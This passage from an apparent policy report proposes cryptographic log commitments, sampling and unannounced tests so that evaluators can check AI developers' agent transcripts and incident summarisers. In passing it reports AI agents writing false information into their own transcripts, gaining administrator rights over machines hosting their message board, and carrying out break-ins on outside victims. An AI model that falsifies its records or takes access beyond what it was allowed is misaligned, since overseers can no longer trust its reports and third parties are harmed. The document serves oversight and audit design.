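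A developer can avoid this problem by publishing a *commitment* in advance. This is a short fingerprint that commits the developer to a set of records without revealing them. No developer appears to have allowed such a check of its agent logs, so the protocol below is a proposal.

1. As an agent writes a transcript, the logging system gives it a number, adds a secret random value, and computes a hash. Without the random value, an outsider could guess the contents of a short record and confirm the guess.
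2. Every hour, software combines all the hashes into one, called the *root*. The developer publishes the root and the number of records, with a timestamp from an outside service.
3. When a test begins, both sides use a public random number that nobody could have known when the roots were published, such as the result of a named lottery draw, to select record numbers.
4. The developer produces each selected record, either for a cleared reader or inside a secure enclave. The evaluator's software recomputes the hash and checks it against the root.
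5. The evaluator publishes how many records the developer could not produce and how many did not match.

The software combines the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. If there are eight records, it hashes their eight hashes in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two to get the root. To prove that record 5 belongs to the set, the developer supplies the record and three hashes: the hash of record 6, the combined hash of 7 and 8, and the combined hash of 1 to 4. Anyone can then recompute the root without seeing the other seven records. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. According to *Right to History* (2026), earlier research showed that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

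The computing needed to hash transcripts should not be an obstacle. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a system for small connected devices that processes more than 130,000 log entries a second. A transcript is much longer than a typical one of these entries, but hashing it still takes far less computing than running the agent that produced it.

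The roots must be stored where the developer can't alter them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Amazon's integrity checks for cloud logs rely on trusting Amazon, so they don't help in a dispute with Amazon. In the design in *Mandato* (2026), an outside authority timestamps regular checkpoints of an agent's log, so an auditor can check the log without trusting its operator. Publishing the roots also prevents a developer from showing different versions of the log to different auditors. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to check the certificates that identify websites.

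Random selection is good at finding large gaps. If 1% of the records are missing, a draw of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the developer removed a single transcript out of 481 million, a draw of 3,000 has about a 1 in 160,000 chance of including it.

The program that feeds the summariser can detect a single missing transcript by hashing every record it receives and recomputing all the roots. If any record is missing or altered, a root will not match. Nobody has to read the transcripts, and attestation can show that the program ran the check.

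Some gaps will be legitimate, for example because a user asked the developer to delete their data. The developer should log each deletion with a reason, so that the evaluator can see whether deletions are unusually common around known incidents. *Mandato* reduces the need for deletion by storing fingerprints of sensitive details instead of the details. The operator can disclose a detail later and prove that it matches its fingerprint.

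### What fingerprints cannot catch

A fingerprint shows only that a record has not changed since the system computed the fingerprint. If an agent's activity never reached the log, or someone altered the record before that point, every check will still pass. An agent can also put false information into its own transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did, and the fingerprint will match the false version.

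For this reason, the system has to compute the fingerprints while the agent is running. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July 2026. The company says that by 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on a group of machines that ran the software hosting the board. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially changed the messages before OpenAI copied them, but could not rule it out. A fingerprint taken on 20 July would have revealed later changes to the copy, but not whether the copy was accurate. Hourly fingerprints stored elsewhere would have exposed any change made to a message after it was fingerprinted. As *Agent Flight Recorder* points out, chained hashes protect only the entries written before an attacker takes over the system.

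An evaluator looking for events the developer never logged needs records that someone else keeps. Suppose a cloud company billed a developer for 1 million hours of computing for agent runs, but the transcripts account for only 930,000. The developer has to explain the other 7%. Some of those hours may be idle time, but some may be runs without a log.

Victims of incidents also have records. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators as well as from AI developers. If outside organisations trace 20 break-ins to a developer's agents and only 17 have a matching transcript in the committed log, the log is incomplete. If all 20 match, that is reassuring only about incidents that victims noticed, and some of the victims in Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing.

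Nor can a commitment repair the past. A developer could fingerprint its 2025 logs today, but this would only prevent further changes.

### Is the tested summariser the one in use?

A developer might submit its best model for a test and use a cheaper one for everyday work. It might also change a prompt a week after the test without considering that the result no longer applies.

To detect this, the developer can compute a hash of everything that affects a summary: the model, the prompts, the filter's rules, the search code, and settings such as how long the model may reason. The developer gives this hash to the evaluator before the test. The everyday system then attaches its own hash to every summary and adds the summary to the committed log. If the evaluator draws 1,000 everyday summaries and 940 carry the tested version's hash, the test result applies to about 94% of the developer's summaries.

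Unless the everyday system runs in an enclave that attests to its software, the evaluator has only the developer's word for which version wrote each summary. The evaluator can check by running the tested version at least twice on some of the same reports. Summaries of the same report will differ somewhat even if the same version wrote them. But if two new summaries of a report usually share 90% of their key facts, and a new and an old one share only 75%, a different version probably wrote the old one.

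The evaluator can also compare results on an announced test with results on reports planted in everyday work. For example, average coverage might be 0.84 on 50 reports in the announced test and 0.71 on 50 similar reports planted without notice. If coverage varies between reports with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference of 0.13 has a margin of error of about 0.06, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer may have used a different version for everyday work, or the same version with less computing time for each report.

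### When to repeat the test

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and should lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. They recommend periodic in-depth audits, reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and continuous automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

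A summariser should be tested again when it gets a new model, prompt or filter, or when the records change, for example through a new log format or the first incidents involving hundreds of agents. If an incident the search missed later comes to light another way, that is also a reason to repeat the test, preferably with planted reports modelled on that incident.

Some tests should come without notice, so that the developer can't prepare for them. A standing agreement could let the evaluator decide by a random draw each week whether to run a test, with a 1 in 13 chance, or about four tests a year. A developer that switched to a worse summariser for eight weeks would then have a 53% chance of avoiding a test. Over 26 weeks, the chance would fall to about 12%. The few staff who know about the planted reports could still warn their colleagues, so the evaluator should ask who these staff are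 and keep the group small.

The evaluator also needs new planted reports each time, because the developer may tune the summariser to the old ones, deliberately or not. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit criteria protected against gaming. If the summariser improves on the old reports but not on similar ones the evaluator kept back, the developer has probably fixed those particular cases rather than the general fault.

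Small repeat tests can miss a real decline. If the detection rate falls from 92% to 80%, two tests with 50 planted reports each will often fail to show a clear difference. With 200 in each test, the fall would usually be clear. The evaluator can reach 200 by combining four unannounced tests, provided the summariser's version hash stayed the same across them.
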